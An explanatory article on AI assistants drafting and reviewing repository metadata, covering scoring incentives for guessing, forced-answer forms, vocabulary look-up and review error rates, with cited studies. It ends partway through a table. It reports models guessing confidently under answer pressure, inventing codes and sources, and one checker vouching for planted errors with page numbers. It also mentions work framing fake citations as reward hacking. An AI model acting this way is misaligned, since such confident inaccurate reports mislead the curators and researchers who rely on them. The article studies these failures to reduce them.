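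Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of being right about the time period of Halvorsen's heating survey. Under ordinary scoring, answering earns 0.6 points on average and a blank earns nothing, so the assistant should answer. With the penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the assistant should leave the field blank. With a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6, so the assistant should fill it in. A repository could choose t by comparing the harm a wrong value does with the good a right value does, and the result might differ between fields.

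But a model that is given the rule may not follow it. The four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models kept giving wrong answers when the penalty far outweighed the reward, while their stated confidence stayed about the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that a model can estimate its chance of being right.

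*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes that incentives are the main problem. It argues that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and that better scoring can change only the form it takes. Its proposed remedy is to add a separate component to the system. Kalai and colleagues had already answered the general claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program that avoids it by abstaining. The program has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program could not draft a catalogue record, and the example leaves open how far training can teach a general-purpose model to abstain at the right times.

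Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Publications are usually listed in many places, such as journal sites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so few should appear only once in a model's training data. Yet chatbots are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result sets a minimum error rate and that models can make further errors for other reasons. A neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a curator cannot judge whether to trust a fact by its frequency alone.

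The proof is sound for the simplified setting it describes, and the survey of benchmarks shows that ordinary scoring favours guessing. The evidence linking those benchmarks to the behaviour of a finished product is weaker. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but does not separate their effects by experiment.

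### Forms that demand an answer

The way a person or program asks for a value can also lead a model to give a definite answer when it is uncertain. Hier and colleagues told the models to return "only the code", and Bombieri and colleagues used similar wording, so the models had no approved way to answer "unknown". The tests therefore show how few codes the models could recall, but not how often they would have abstained if allowed to.

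An assistant may invent an answer even when the prompt allows it to abstain, if the prompt describes only the format of an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with the day and month if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The clearest measurement comes from their 2026 paper, in which GPT-5-mini answered the SimpleQA questions under two sets of instructions. With the plain questions, it declined 63.2% of the time, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it declined just 1.5% of the time. Right answers rose to 21.8% and wrong ones to 76.7%, nearly ten more wrong answers for each additional right one. The instruction changed results very little for o4-mini, an older model that already answered almost everything.

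A required field can have the same effect as that instruction. Suppose a program fills in a deposit form from an assistant's output, and the form will not accept a blank licence. If the depositor's files do not mention a licence and the program keeps prompting the assistant until it gives one, the assistant may supply a common licence such as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. That would happen to be correct for Halvorsen's survey, but for another depositor it could lead the public to believe that they may reuse data when the owner never agreed to it.

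Restricting the output to a fixed list creates a similar problem. A program can enforce the list by rejecting any other answer and asking again. It can also block, at each step, any word or part of a word that would lead to a value outside the list. The model then has to divide all its probability among the remaining values.

Suppose that, for Halvorsen's survey, a model gives a 70% probability to some version of "cannot tell", 12% to "energy costs", 10% to "poverty" and 8% to "housing". If the list of allowed answers contains only the three subject terms, their probabilities become 40%, 33% and 27%. The program enters "energy costs", and the record does not show that "cannot tell" was the most probable answer.

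Kalai and colleagues also give the minimum error rate for a question that has exactly one right answer when the model cannot abstain. With C choices, this minimum is 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the model's lowest possible error rate in judging which answers are valid. A model that cannot tell the choices apart at all makes that judgment wrongly 50% of the time, so with four choices its minimum is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 75%, the same as for picking at random. If none of the listed values is right, as can happen with laboratory tests that fit no single class, any choice is wrong.

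A fixed list prevents invented terms, but in some cases the assistant will choose a valid term that is wrong instead. If the list includes "unknown", or a required field accepts it, the assistant can enter that instead of guessing. The curator can then see which fields still need work. In the 4-H test, most of ChatGPT's "unknown" values were correct.

Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain too much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises several studies in which how abstention was offered mattered more than the penalty for errors. In one, adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions. In another, telling Llama-3-8B that it could say "I don't know" made it stop answering most questions. An institution that adds the option should therefore test it on items whose values are already known, and count both the good values lost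 and the bad ones avoided.

There is good evidence that pressure to answer produces errors, because GPT-5-mini received the same questions both times. But these studies used trivia and other short questions, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a catalogue form.

### Earlier output becomes input

When an assistant drafts several records in one session, it usually predicts each new record from text that includes the earlier ones. This can help keep the records consistent, but it can also create or repeat mistakes. ChatGPT, for example, invented file formats modeled on a correct one and based a record on a transcription it had fabricated.

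These cases fit the way models work. A model calculates the probability of each word from all the words before it, including the words it wrote itself. That calculation doesn't guarantee that a sentence from the source will count for more than one the model invented earlier. If an assistant first writes that a video cassette is a brochure, a page count may then become more likely than a running time.

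There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. Kalai and colleagues list two related ideas from earlier research but test neither. In snowballing, one error tends to lead to others that agree with it. Exposure bias can arise because a model learns from text that people wrote but must later continue text it wrote itself. Kalai and colleagues also caution against blaming hallucination on word-by-word writing itself, since their proof applies to any method of producing text. An error can therefore begin with a rare fact and then spread because it remains in the session.

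A model can repeat an error even when nothing earlier in the session caused it. Bombieri and colleagues asked about each term in a separate prompt, and the models still repeatedly gave the same wrong codes. GPT-4 produced only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 Gene Ontology terms, and Pythia produced 30 for the 15,543 Uberon terms. If the same wrong collection name appears in twenty records, it might be a mistake carried forward from the first record, or twenty separate guesses that happened to match.

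The curator can look for the source of the name by running some of the later items again, each in a new session with the same prompt. If the name disappears, it probably came from the earlier records. If it still appears, the model or the prompt is more likely the cause. Starting a new session for each item would stop errors in earlier records from carrying over into later ones. Within a single record, the assistant also needs to work from the original scan at each step, not from its own transcription.

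## How much does it help to give the assistant sources and vocabularies to consult?

Grounding means giving the assistant material to consult so that it doesn't have to answer from memory. The material can be the item itself, a summary of the data with facts such as the years a survey covers, or the official vocabulary for a field. An assistant often needs a vocabulary as well as information about the item. To assign a subject code to a survey, for example, it needs to know what questions the survey included and which code the vocabulary lists for that subject.

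### Supplying the item or a summary of the data

In the simplest version, a program pastes the item's text into the prompt and tells the model to rely on it. Many datasets are too large for this, so the program can instead compute a profile, a short summary of, for example, the kinds of things the data describe and the places and periods they cover. Or it can use an agent, a model that works in several steps and can run searches, to explore the data directly.

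Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Faithful or Findable?*, compared these approaches on RDF datasets, which store facts as three-part statements such as "Duluth, is located in, Minnesota". They tested six settings:

- rewriting the existing metadata with nothing else to consult
- rewriting it with a profile of the data as well
- writing a new title, description and tags from the profile alone
- doing the same with the original title as a hint
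- having an agent explore the data and write the new metadata
- giving that agent the original title as a hint

They then searched 996 datasets for 37 topics, once by matching words and once by using embeddings to match meanings. The search score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant datasets appear near the top of the first ten results.

The faithfulness test used 150 of the datasets. A language model split the generated metadata into individual claims, and a judge model labelled each one as supported, partially supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence.

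| Setting | Search score, words | Search score, embeddings | Claims supported | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original metadata | 0.449 | 0.563 | not judged | not judged |
| Free rewrite | 0.478 | 0.577 | 53% | 5.2% |
| Rewrite with profile | 0.464 | 0.565 | 82% | 0.6% |
| Profile only | 0.336 | 0.374 | 70% | 0.6% |
| Profile and title | 0.432 | 0.488 | 79% | 1.5% |
| Agent | 0.349 | 0.418 | 65% | 2.0% |
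| Agent and title | 0.411 | 0.498 | 62% | 3.7% |

Free rewriting ranked best in search but had the smallest share of supported claims. Terrenzi and Ayvaz suspect that these results are connected, because an unsupported phrase can still match what people search for. Suppose an assistant adds "fuel poverty among older residents" to the description of Halvorsen's heating survey. More people would find the survey, but some would download it for data on older residents and discover that she didn't ask respondents their age.

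Free rewriting's advantage in search was also small. It scored about 0.03 higher than the original metadata with word matching and 0.01 higher with embeddings, but slightly lower on some of the study's other search measures. Adding the profile lowered the search score by about 0.01 and produced many more supported claims.

However, the rise from 53% to 82% probably overstates the benefit of the profile. The judge checked free rewrites only against the original metadata, so it would count a true claim about the data as unsupported if that metadata didn't include it. For rewrites with a profile, the judge could check claims against the profile too. The fall in the share of contradicted claims, from 5.2% to 0.6%, is better evidence that the profile helped, because it happened even though the additional source gave the judge more chances to find a contradiction.

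The agent could consult the entire dataset, but only 65% of its claims were supported. It sometimes misstated what kind of thing the data described or how much they covered. Access to the source therefore does not guarantee a faithful description. The result doesn't show that agents are worse than profiles, because the agent ran on a different model from the other settings and its judge checked claims against the full data.

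At first glance, the results in *Less Is More?* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2026) suggest that grounding makes descriptions worse. The researchers asked four small open models to describe 252 datasets from London's open data portal. They gave the models only the title at first, then added the column headings, and then a few rows of data. Another model scored each description from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity and coverage.

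Adding the column headings to the title lowered the average score by 0.07 to 0.22 points, depending on the model. Adding sample rows then raised it by 0.02 to 0.12 points, but all four models still scored lower on average than they had with the title alone.

But the judge could not check whether the descriptions were true. Given only the title "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", Llama 3.1 wrote a fluent account of the dataset's purpose and invented variables and data sources. Given the column headings, it produced a dry list of tables that used the abbreviation LSOA (a small area used for statistics in England) without explaining it. Given the sample rows, it identified a group of coded columns as categories of financial participation. A researcher could do more with this last description than with the first, although it is less pleasant to read.

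Gan and colleagues treat their scores as a measure of perceived quality. They recommend giving the assistant sample rows rather than column headings alone, and explicitly telling it to write plainly. Their results and those of Terrenzi and Ayvaz suggest that a repository choosing a method by search ranking or readability could end up with the least grounded one.

More source text can also cause errors. In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on experiments from the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public repository of data on gene activity. One task was to identify the strain of mouse in each experiment. For 291 experiments with a published paper, they ran the model with and without text from the paper. Adding the text raised the share of exactly right answers from 72.2% to 75.9%, a difference that could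 be due to chance. In eight experiments, the added text caused an error, apparently because the paper also mentioned other strains.

### Looking terms up in the official vocabulary

A source can show that a survey is about heating, but the assistant still has to describe it using terms from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is short, a program can put all of it in the prompt, as Rogic and colleagues did with 156 mouse strains. If it is longer, the program has to search the vocabulary for relevant terms.

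Tang and Jiang (2025), in *Better Recommendations*, describe a search loop for Library of Congress Subject Headings. A similar loop for Halvorsen's survey might run as follows:

1. The assistant reads the methods note and suggests "household heating", "energy costs" and "heating equipment industry".
2. A program searches the vocabulary for each term. It finds exact matches for the last two. For "household heating" it finds only similar terms, the closest of which is "home heating".
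3. The program adds these results to the assistant's prompt.
4. The assistant keeps the two exact matches and replaces "household heating" with "home heating". If the search had found nothing close, the assistant should have dropped the term.
5. The curator sees the final list, with a link from each term to its official entry.

The loop kept a nonexistent term out of the record. However, it also confirmed "heating equipment industry", which is in the vocabulary but doesn't fit because Halvorsen surveyed households, not manufacturers.

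Tang and Jiang built their loop into a customised version of ChatGPT, a browser extension that uses Google's Gemini, and a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. They say cataloguers responded enthusiastically to the first two, but give no accuracy figures.

*Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, published by Atla, an association of religion and theology libraries, gives a cataloguer's rough estimates of accuracy for a browser extension that recommends Library of Congress Subject Headings. The reviewer estimated 50% to 60% accuracy for theses in science and engineering and 70% to 80% in the humanities. The extension marks existing headings in green and made-up ones in red, but the reviewer found that the existing headings were often too broad or irrelevant. It also did not offer subdivisions, where many of the errors in earlier tests occurred.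 The reviewer still found it a useful starting point for unfamiliar subjects.

Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), a team at Stanford University, measured the benefit of look-up more carefully in *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent*. They used templates from CEDAR, the metadata system they develop, to convert 839 old records from HuBMAP, a project that maps the cells of the human body. Each template is a machine-readable form that defines a record's fields and the values each field accepts. A biologist had already converted the same records by hand, which gave the researchers reference labels.

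One study compared two systems, both running on GPT-5.6-Terra. One received the names of the new fields and of the vocabularies, and had to supply the terms without looking them up. The other, an agent called ARMS, could fetch the full template and search BioPortal, a collection of more than 1,200 biomedical ontologies. For one record, the search for "NovaSeq", a family of gene sequencing machines, returned several candidates. ARMS chose "NovaSeq 6000" because another field named a chemical kit for that machine.

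In fields that take their values from an ontology, giving the assistant both ontology search and a template raised precision from 36% to 92% and recall from 33% to 80%. Search alone raised precision to 80% and recall to 57%. The template added the rest by explaining what each field means and which part of an ontology to search. In the other fields, the template alone raised precision from 70% to 94%.

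Many of the records contain the same values, so a system can score well by getting one common value right. When Hardi and colleagues counted each distinct ontology value equally, ARMS still raised recall substantially, from 30% to 67%, but it missed about a third of the distinct values.

An earlier CEDAR study shows that a template can help even without look-up. In *Toward Total Recall*, Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen (2025) had GPT-4 correct 4,800 records of biological samples from cancer research, using the text of a template that named the ontology for each field but did not include its terms. Searches by tissue found an average of 18% of the relevant samples with the original records and 63% with the corrected ones. Many of the corrections, such as changing the tissue "lung cancer" to "lung", needed only common words that GPT-4 could supply from memory.

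Sundaram and colleagues scored the results against silver labels they had made with simple keyword rules, so the figures are approximate. They also noticed that GPT-4 sometimes changed a correct value, such as "blood", to "lung". This happened mostly in long records, probably because lungs came up elsewhere in the text. Both words are valid tissue names, so a vocabulary check would have accepted the change.

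Searching the web appears to help less than searching the official vocabulary. *MetaBench* (2025) tested whether models could match the codes that different databases use for metabolites, the small molecules that the body makes and breaks down. Five models got less than 1% right from memory and between 20% and 41% right with web search. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a model connected to an official medical vocabulary returned an existing code with the matching name for all 48 medications in the first test. The tasks differ, so the size of the gap means little. But an official service returns each code with its name, while a web search may lead to a page that doesn't contain the code.

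In *AI semantics for biomedical data integration*, McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2026) give an example of an error that look-up prevents. They work mainly at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which runs an ontology search service. They asked GPT-5 for the main signs of bronchiectasis, a lung disease, in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. Its answer included "Excessive sputum production" with the code HP:0031251, which is the real code for "Abnormal subclavian artery morphology", a malformed artery below the collarbone.

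They then connected an agent to the institute's search service and gave it a figure from a review article showing the disease's four main features. The agent returned valid terms for all four. The figure supplied medical facts that GPT-5 had to recall in the first test, so the improvement could come from the figure, the look-up or both.

### Why valid but wrong values remain

Having an assistant look up codes in a vocabulary should stop it from giving codes that don't exist, but it cannot ensure that a real code fits the item. Ahn and colleagues provide the clearest test of this. Their system converts terms in hospital records to OMOP, a standard for health research data, and must search the official vocabulary before it gives a code.

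Without the search, the model coded none of the 48 medications correctly. Five of its codes did not exist, and the other 43 were real codes for something else. Checking that each code exists would have caught only those five, while comparing each code's official name with the medication's name would have caught all 48.

The researchers then tested the system with look-up on 150 terms for measurements, procedures and medications. Every code it gave existed. Two medical experts rated its answers for the 142 terms that human specialists had also converted. They judged 99 answers to be the best choice, 31 usable and 12, or 8.5%, completely wrong. Checking that each code existed and matched the name beside it would not have caught those 12.

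These errors are not necessarily a reason to prefer manual work, since the experts judged 35 of the human specialists' 142 answers completely wrong. However, the comparison leaves out eight terms that the specialists found no match for. The system gave each one a code, and the ratings don't show whether those codes were suitable or whether it should have left the terms blank.

Automatically replacing invented terms with real ones can still leave wrong headings. *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* tested this approach with the small model Llama-3.1-8b. After the model suggested headings for a book, a program replaced any that did not exist with the Library of Congress heading closest in meaning. This raised recall from 43% to 52%, but precision only from 8% to 9%. In the most precise version, which also limited the number of headings, precision rose from 21% to 26%. Every heading was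 valid, but about three quarters still differed from those the cataloguers had chosen. Any that were wrong, and not just different, would be harder to spot because the program had turned obviously invented headings into real ones.

In Rogic and colleagues' work on GEO, GPT-4o correctly annotated 77% of 6,013 mouse experiments when the prompt contained the full list of strains. It correctly annotated only 59% of 3,377 experiments on cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for research. The cell line vocabulary had 46,032 terms, too many for the prompt, so the model first named the cell line in its own words. A search then found the 50 most similar terms, and the model chose one.

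Each step could go wrong. In one experiment, the model took "NoCa" for a cell line, though it was the researchers' label for patients with no cancer. A search for the most similar terms returns candidates even when the name is not a cell line. In another experiment, the model correctly identified "BJ cells", but the right term ranked 87th in the search, so it was not among the 50 candidates, and the model chose "BJ-derived cell line" instead. In a third, the right term was 13th on the list, but the model picked a specific cell line that nothing in the source supported.

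GPT-4o also tended to choose a strain that was too specific, such as C57BL/6J when the source supported only C57BL/6. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it to prefer the most general strain consistent with the evidence reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were not significantly better than GPT-4o on samples of 500 experiments.

The type of search matters too. At EMBL-EBI, a text search for "CABG", the abbreviation for a heart bypass operation, ranked a term about dates as animal feed first because its code contained those letters. A search with embeddings found the operation. But for "mucus hypersecretion", embedding search ranked a zebrafish trait first, with a similarity of 90.7%, ahead of the human symptom at 83.4%. A program that always accepted the top result would assign the zebrafish term to a human patient. Showing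 the assistant several candidates, along with the species and other context, gives it a chance to choose the right one. In Rogic and colleagues' tests, the number of candidates made little difference as long as there were at least 20.

Look-up also doesn't help when the assistant puts information in the wrong field, because the value has the right format and does appear in the source. Hardi and colleagues counted 157 distinct cases in which ARMS entered a value that differed from the biologist's or filled a field that the biologist had left blank. In 94 of them, it apparently used the wrong field of the old record. For example, it copied the number of cycles into the field for the number of imaging rounds.

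Sometimes the vocabulary has no suitable term. In *Context-aware LLM extraction and controlled-vocabulary normalization of GEO transcriptomic sample metadata*, Szczepaniak and Wren (2026) used a language model to extract the tissue, condition and treatment from human samples in GEO and match them to official vocabularies. When the right term existed, their matches were 98% to 99% accurate. But they could assign an identifier to only 81% of the tissue labels, 63% of the conditions and 23% of the treatments. Repository staff who saw only the accuracy figure might expect nearly complete records.

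ARMS leaves a field blank when it finds no valid value. As a result, 304 of its 461 distinct disagreements with the biologist were omissions. When the system without look-up disagreed with the biologist, it mostly entered a different value. Of the ARMS omissions, 205 were old sample identifiers that the biologist had kept even though they broke the template's rules. For another 75, the old record lacked enough information, and the biologist had drawn on outside knowledge, such as how a laboratory kit works.

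When a vocabulary lacks the right term, the alternative to a blank is often a broader term. In the GWAS Catalog, a database of studies that link genes to traits, 4,494 studies carry the term "blood metabolite level" because the ontology had no terms for the particular substances. The term is accurate, but a researcher interested in one substance cannot use it to find the right studies. McLaughlin and colleagues now have agents draft the missing terms, which human editors review. The agents can create duplicates. In a test, the agent added a new term for "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for hemochromatosis, although the ontology already contained hemochromatosis. Two of the three human curators made the same mistake.

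## What goes wrong when an assistant reviews a dataset or an existing record?

When an assistant reviews a record, the fields are already filled in and most of the values are probably right. The assistant flags the ones that seem wrong and usually proposes corrections. Suppose Halvorsen's record gives the time period of her heating survey as 2021, when the data cover 2015 to 2019. If the assistant doesn't flag the date, it has missed a fault. If it flags the date but proposes 2015-2021, it has found a real fault, but its fix is wrong. If it flags her licence as unsuitable for survey data, when the licence is valid and she chose it on purpose, it has raised a false alarm.

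A bad draft creates a poor record, but a bad review can also replace a correct value that a person entered with care, or make a faulty record look as if it had passed a check.

### Missed faults, false alarms and wrong fixes

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured all three errors, but on published AI research papers rather than metadata. The checker used GPT-5 to list objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. A second GPT-5 step removed false alarms, and a third proposed fixes.

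The researchers examined all 316 flags that the checker raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. They also judged its fixes for 240 of the confirmed mistakes. It reported "No immediate fix" for 33 and proposed fixes for the other 207, of which 157 were right and 50, about a quarter, were wrong or inadequate.

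Many of the false alarms came from misread text or unusual conventions. In one paper, text extraction software dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the formula as wrong. Another paper used Z for something that most papers use a different letter for. A repository's house rules could cause similar false alarms in metadata.

When an assistant misses an error, it can also give false reassurance. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) planted errors in a table summarising ten sources for a literature review, then asked a language model to check it. The model described nine of the ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also missed 40 cells whose contents had been swapped between columns or rows, and cited page numbers for them. A curator who took the page numbers as proof of a careful check would have accepted all 40.

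Subtle faults are easier to miss than crude ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot altered citations in legal texts. They caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the cited page did not support the claim, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest examples from court opinions. They often accepted a page because it discussed the same topic as the claim. With prompts that tied them more closely to the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Valid but wrong metadata values pose a similar problem. For example, the wrong year, 2021, does appear in Halvorsen's methods note.

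Published scores can hide wrong fixes. *TabClean* (2026), which tests programs that clean tables, counts replacing one wrong value with another as a missed fault. It counts a change as a false positive only if the original value was correct. If a tool changed 100 faulty cells, 70 to the right value and 30 to another wrong one, its precision under this rule would be 100%.

### The World Bank's reviewer

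The World Bank's *Metadata Reviewer* describes software that checks dataset metadata in five steps. Each step, which the World Bank calls an agent, uses the same language model with different instructions. The software outputs a list of flags, each with a category, a severity score, the current value and a suggested correction.

| Step | What it does | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
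|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | Lists possible faults in the record | Missed typos and contradictions between fields | Missing a fault that only the data files would reveal |
| Second scan | Searches the record again | Some oversights in the first scan | Missing a fault that the model overlooks both times |
| Critic | Deletes flags that match its exclusion rules | Predictable false alarms, such as complaints about spacing | Plausible false alarms outside those rules |
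| Categoriser | Gives each remaining flag one of six labels | A disorganised list | Any of the three review errors |
| Severity scorer | Rates each flag from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) | Trivial flags hiding serious ones | A low rating for a serious fault |

The scans receive only the metadata record. The model can detect that a time period of 2021 conflicts with Halvorsen's title if the title includes "2015-2019", but if the title has no dates, the record may contain nothing that reveals the error.

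The second scan helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each scan finds 60% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both scans miss a given fault 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they find 84%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the total stays at 60%. Since both scans use the same model, the real total is probably somewhere in between. The second scan can also add false alarms.

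The critic's default rules also delete flags for some real faults. According to the World Bank's *Implementation of ai4data.metadata.reviewer*, the critic removes every flag about certain fields, including topics, tags, contacts and version dates. It also removes flags about missing fields, even though one of the six categories is for missing information. If someone had labelled Halvorsen's survey "heating equipment industry" in the topics field, the scans might flag the error, but the critic would delete the flag. Subject terms are among the weakest parts of machine-drafted records, so this is a serious drawback for an institution that wants to check such drafts. The institution can write its own instructions for the agents and drop the rule.

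There is no step for checking whether the suggested corrections are right. Severity scores are also uncertain. In the test of research papers, human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, but the checker had marked only 62 of those 86 as substantive. A curator who read only the most severe flags would have missed the other 24.

The World Bank's *Agentic AI Approach* recommends leaving schema checks, code lists and format rules to ordinary programs, which give the same answer every time. It also says the AI reviewer keeps no memory between runs, so a false alarm that a curator dismisses this month may return next month. The documentation gives no accuracy figures for the reviewer.

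### Tests with hidden faults

*DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of whether models can find problems in datasets. It uses 221 real problems that users or maintainers had reported on eight dataset platforms, including Kaggle and Hugging Face. In one, a documentation file described 194 stories when the data contained 190. In another, a table listed Benjamin Sasse as a member of the 118th US Congress, although he had resigned. The test gave models the files as they stood before anyone fixed them, with four levels of hints. A model succeeded if it identified the known problem and pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence.

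| Model | No hint | General description of the fault | Also the files involved | Also part of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 52% | 52% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 42% | 48% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 40% | 40% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 27% | 35% | 67% |

The column without hints is closest to a curator's situation, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a new deposit. The general description of the fault improved every model's score considerably, which suggests that asking about specific kinds of fault may help. But the hint described a fault that was certainly present, whereas most items on a checklist of possible faults would not apply to a given dataset. Letting DeepSeek-R1 consult guides to dataset curation raised its score with the fullest hint to 78%, the best in the study, but did not help without a hint.

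These scores don't measure false alarms. GPT-4o graded the answers and was told to give full marks for finding the known problem, even if the answer also included unrelated ones. A model that made fifty objections could pass if one of them identified the known problem. Penalising the extra objections would not be entirely fair, since the files may contain real faults that nobody has reported.

Newer models do better on related tasks. For *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in public tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them using Python. The models answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality correctly, and the weakest scored 77.6%. However, the questions described the kind of problem to look for. For example, one gave the number of rows with implausible values and asked which rows they were.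 This is more like DCA-Bench with hints, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much better current models are at finding faults without help.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI reviews benchmarks, which are collections of test problems for AI, without hints about individual faults. The faults included unclear instructions and wrong reference answers. Claude Opus 4.7 reported a major fault in 25.7% of 34,285 problems. People checked 56 of its reports of major faults and judged 73% fully right and 91% at least partly right.

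To measure recall, the researchers compared an audit by the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 with 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had found themselves. The model, which could read recordings of AI agents attempting the problems, found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Across eight benchmarks, an audit without such recordings flagged on average only about half of the major faults that an audit with them reported. Similarly, a reviewer that sees only a metadata record will probably miss faults that it would find with the data and codebook.

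Models can also find faults that people have overlooked. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in a scientific benchmark that experts had already checked several times, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. However, when Wang and colleagues compared tools on the same benchmark, the paper's tool returned 31 findings using Claude Opus 4.6, and 58% of them at least partly matched a confirmed defect. Some of the rest may be real faults that nobody has confirmed.

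### Why most flags can be false

When correct values greatly outnumber faulty ones, an assistant can raise more false alarms than true ones, even if it finds most faults and rarely flags a correct value.

In an invented example, a repository has 20,000 fields, of which 400 (2%) are wrong. Its assistant flags 320 (80%) of the wrong fields, but also 588 (3%) of the 19,600 correct ones. Only about 35% of its 908 flags are right.

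The table repeats the calculation for cleaner and dirtier records. The last column shows what would happen if the repository accepted every suggestion. It assumes that 75% of the fixes for real faults are right, close to the share in the test of research papers, and that every false alarm replaces a correct value with a wrong one.

| Fields wrong at the start | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Fields wrong after accepting every suggestion |
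|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.5%) | 80 | 597 | 12% | 637 |
| 400 (2%) | 320 | 588 | 35% | 748 |
| 2,000 (10%) | 1,600 | 540 | 75% | 1,340 |

The assistant performs equally well in all three rows, but its flags become less reliable as the records get cleaner, because there are fewer faults to find and about as many correct values to flag by mistake. If a repository's curator corrected the 320 faults found in the first run, 80 would remain. Even if the assistant found 80% of those on a second run, fewer than 10% of its new flags would be right.

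For the same reason, a precision figure from a test may not hold for a repository's own records. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, combined rules from physics, comparisons between sources and a statistical model to check data taken from scientific papers. In a controlled test, the checks found 81% of the errors with 85% precision. If, for illustration, 15% of the test records were wrong, the checks would have flagged about 2.5% of the correct records. At the same rates, in a collection where only 2% of the records were wrong, precision would fall to about 40%.

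In *Reading the Data Back*, Kulikowski (2026) used fixed rules to screen 4,868 deposited political science datasets for statistical models that did not suit the data. The program flagged 965 deposits, and an AI-assisted check upheld 55% of a sample of 119 flags. Kulikowski warns that a flag can also mean the program misread a column.

The false alarm rate can vary widely between models. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), five models judged 15 correct database queries. Two flagged none as defective, while another flagged 47%. Fifteen queries are too few to rank the models, but a rate near 47% would make an assistant useless for reviewing mostly clean records.

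A filter such as the World Bank's critic can help. Suppose that, in the example with 400 wrong fields, it removes two thirds of the false flags and a tenth of the true ones. That leaves 196 false flags and 288 true ones, so about 60% of the remaining flags are correct, but the number of missed faults rises from 80 to 112.

Accepting every suggestion without checking would nearly double the number of wrong fields in that example, from 400 to 748. At these rates, accepting everything reduces errors only if more than about 4.8% of the fields are wrong at the start. Below that point, false alarms add more errors than the correct fixes remove. The actual number of added errors might be smaller, since some false alarms would only reword a value without making it wrong.

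A list of flags that is only 35% right can still be worthwhile if a curator checks it. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), which proposes using models to audit the labels of laboratory tests, puts the cost of running the model at $3 to $9 per 1,000 records. Staff time costs more. Checking the 908 flags at two minutes each would take about 30 hours and could correct 320 of the 400 faults, while checking all 20,000 fields would take about 667 hours. This comparison assumes that the curator judges every flag correctly, even after hundreds of false alarms.

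## Why are errors hardest to catch in new or ambiguous cases?

A curator usually catches an assistant's error by comparing the value with the item, the vocabulary's definition or similar records. These comparisons work less well when the case is rare, as it would be if Halvorsen's heating survey were the only one of its kind in the repository. They also work less well when the source lacks the needed information, just as her files don't state the licence, or when several answers are defensible. For example, two good curators may disagree about whether a survey of heating bills belongs under "poverty".

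All three situations occur in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* Van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, label bioassays, which are laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system. The assays came from PubChem, the largest public database of chemicals. The models read each assay's title, description, comments and protocol, then had to choose one of five formats from the BioAssay Ontology. The prompt included the formats' definitions.

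### Rare cases

For 1,097 of the assays, the reference labels came from ChEMBL, a database that curators compile mainly from published papers. The table compares those labels with the answer most of the models gave. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| Format | What the assay uses | Assays | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
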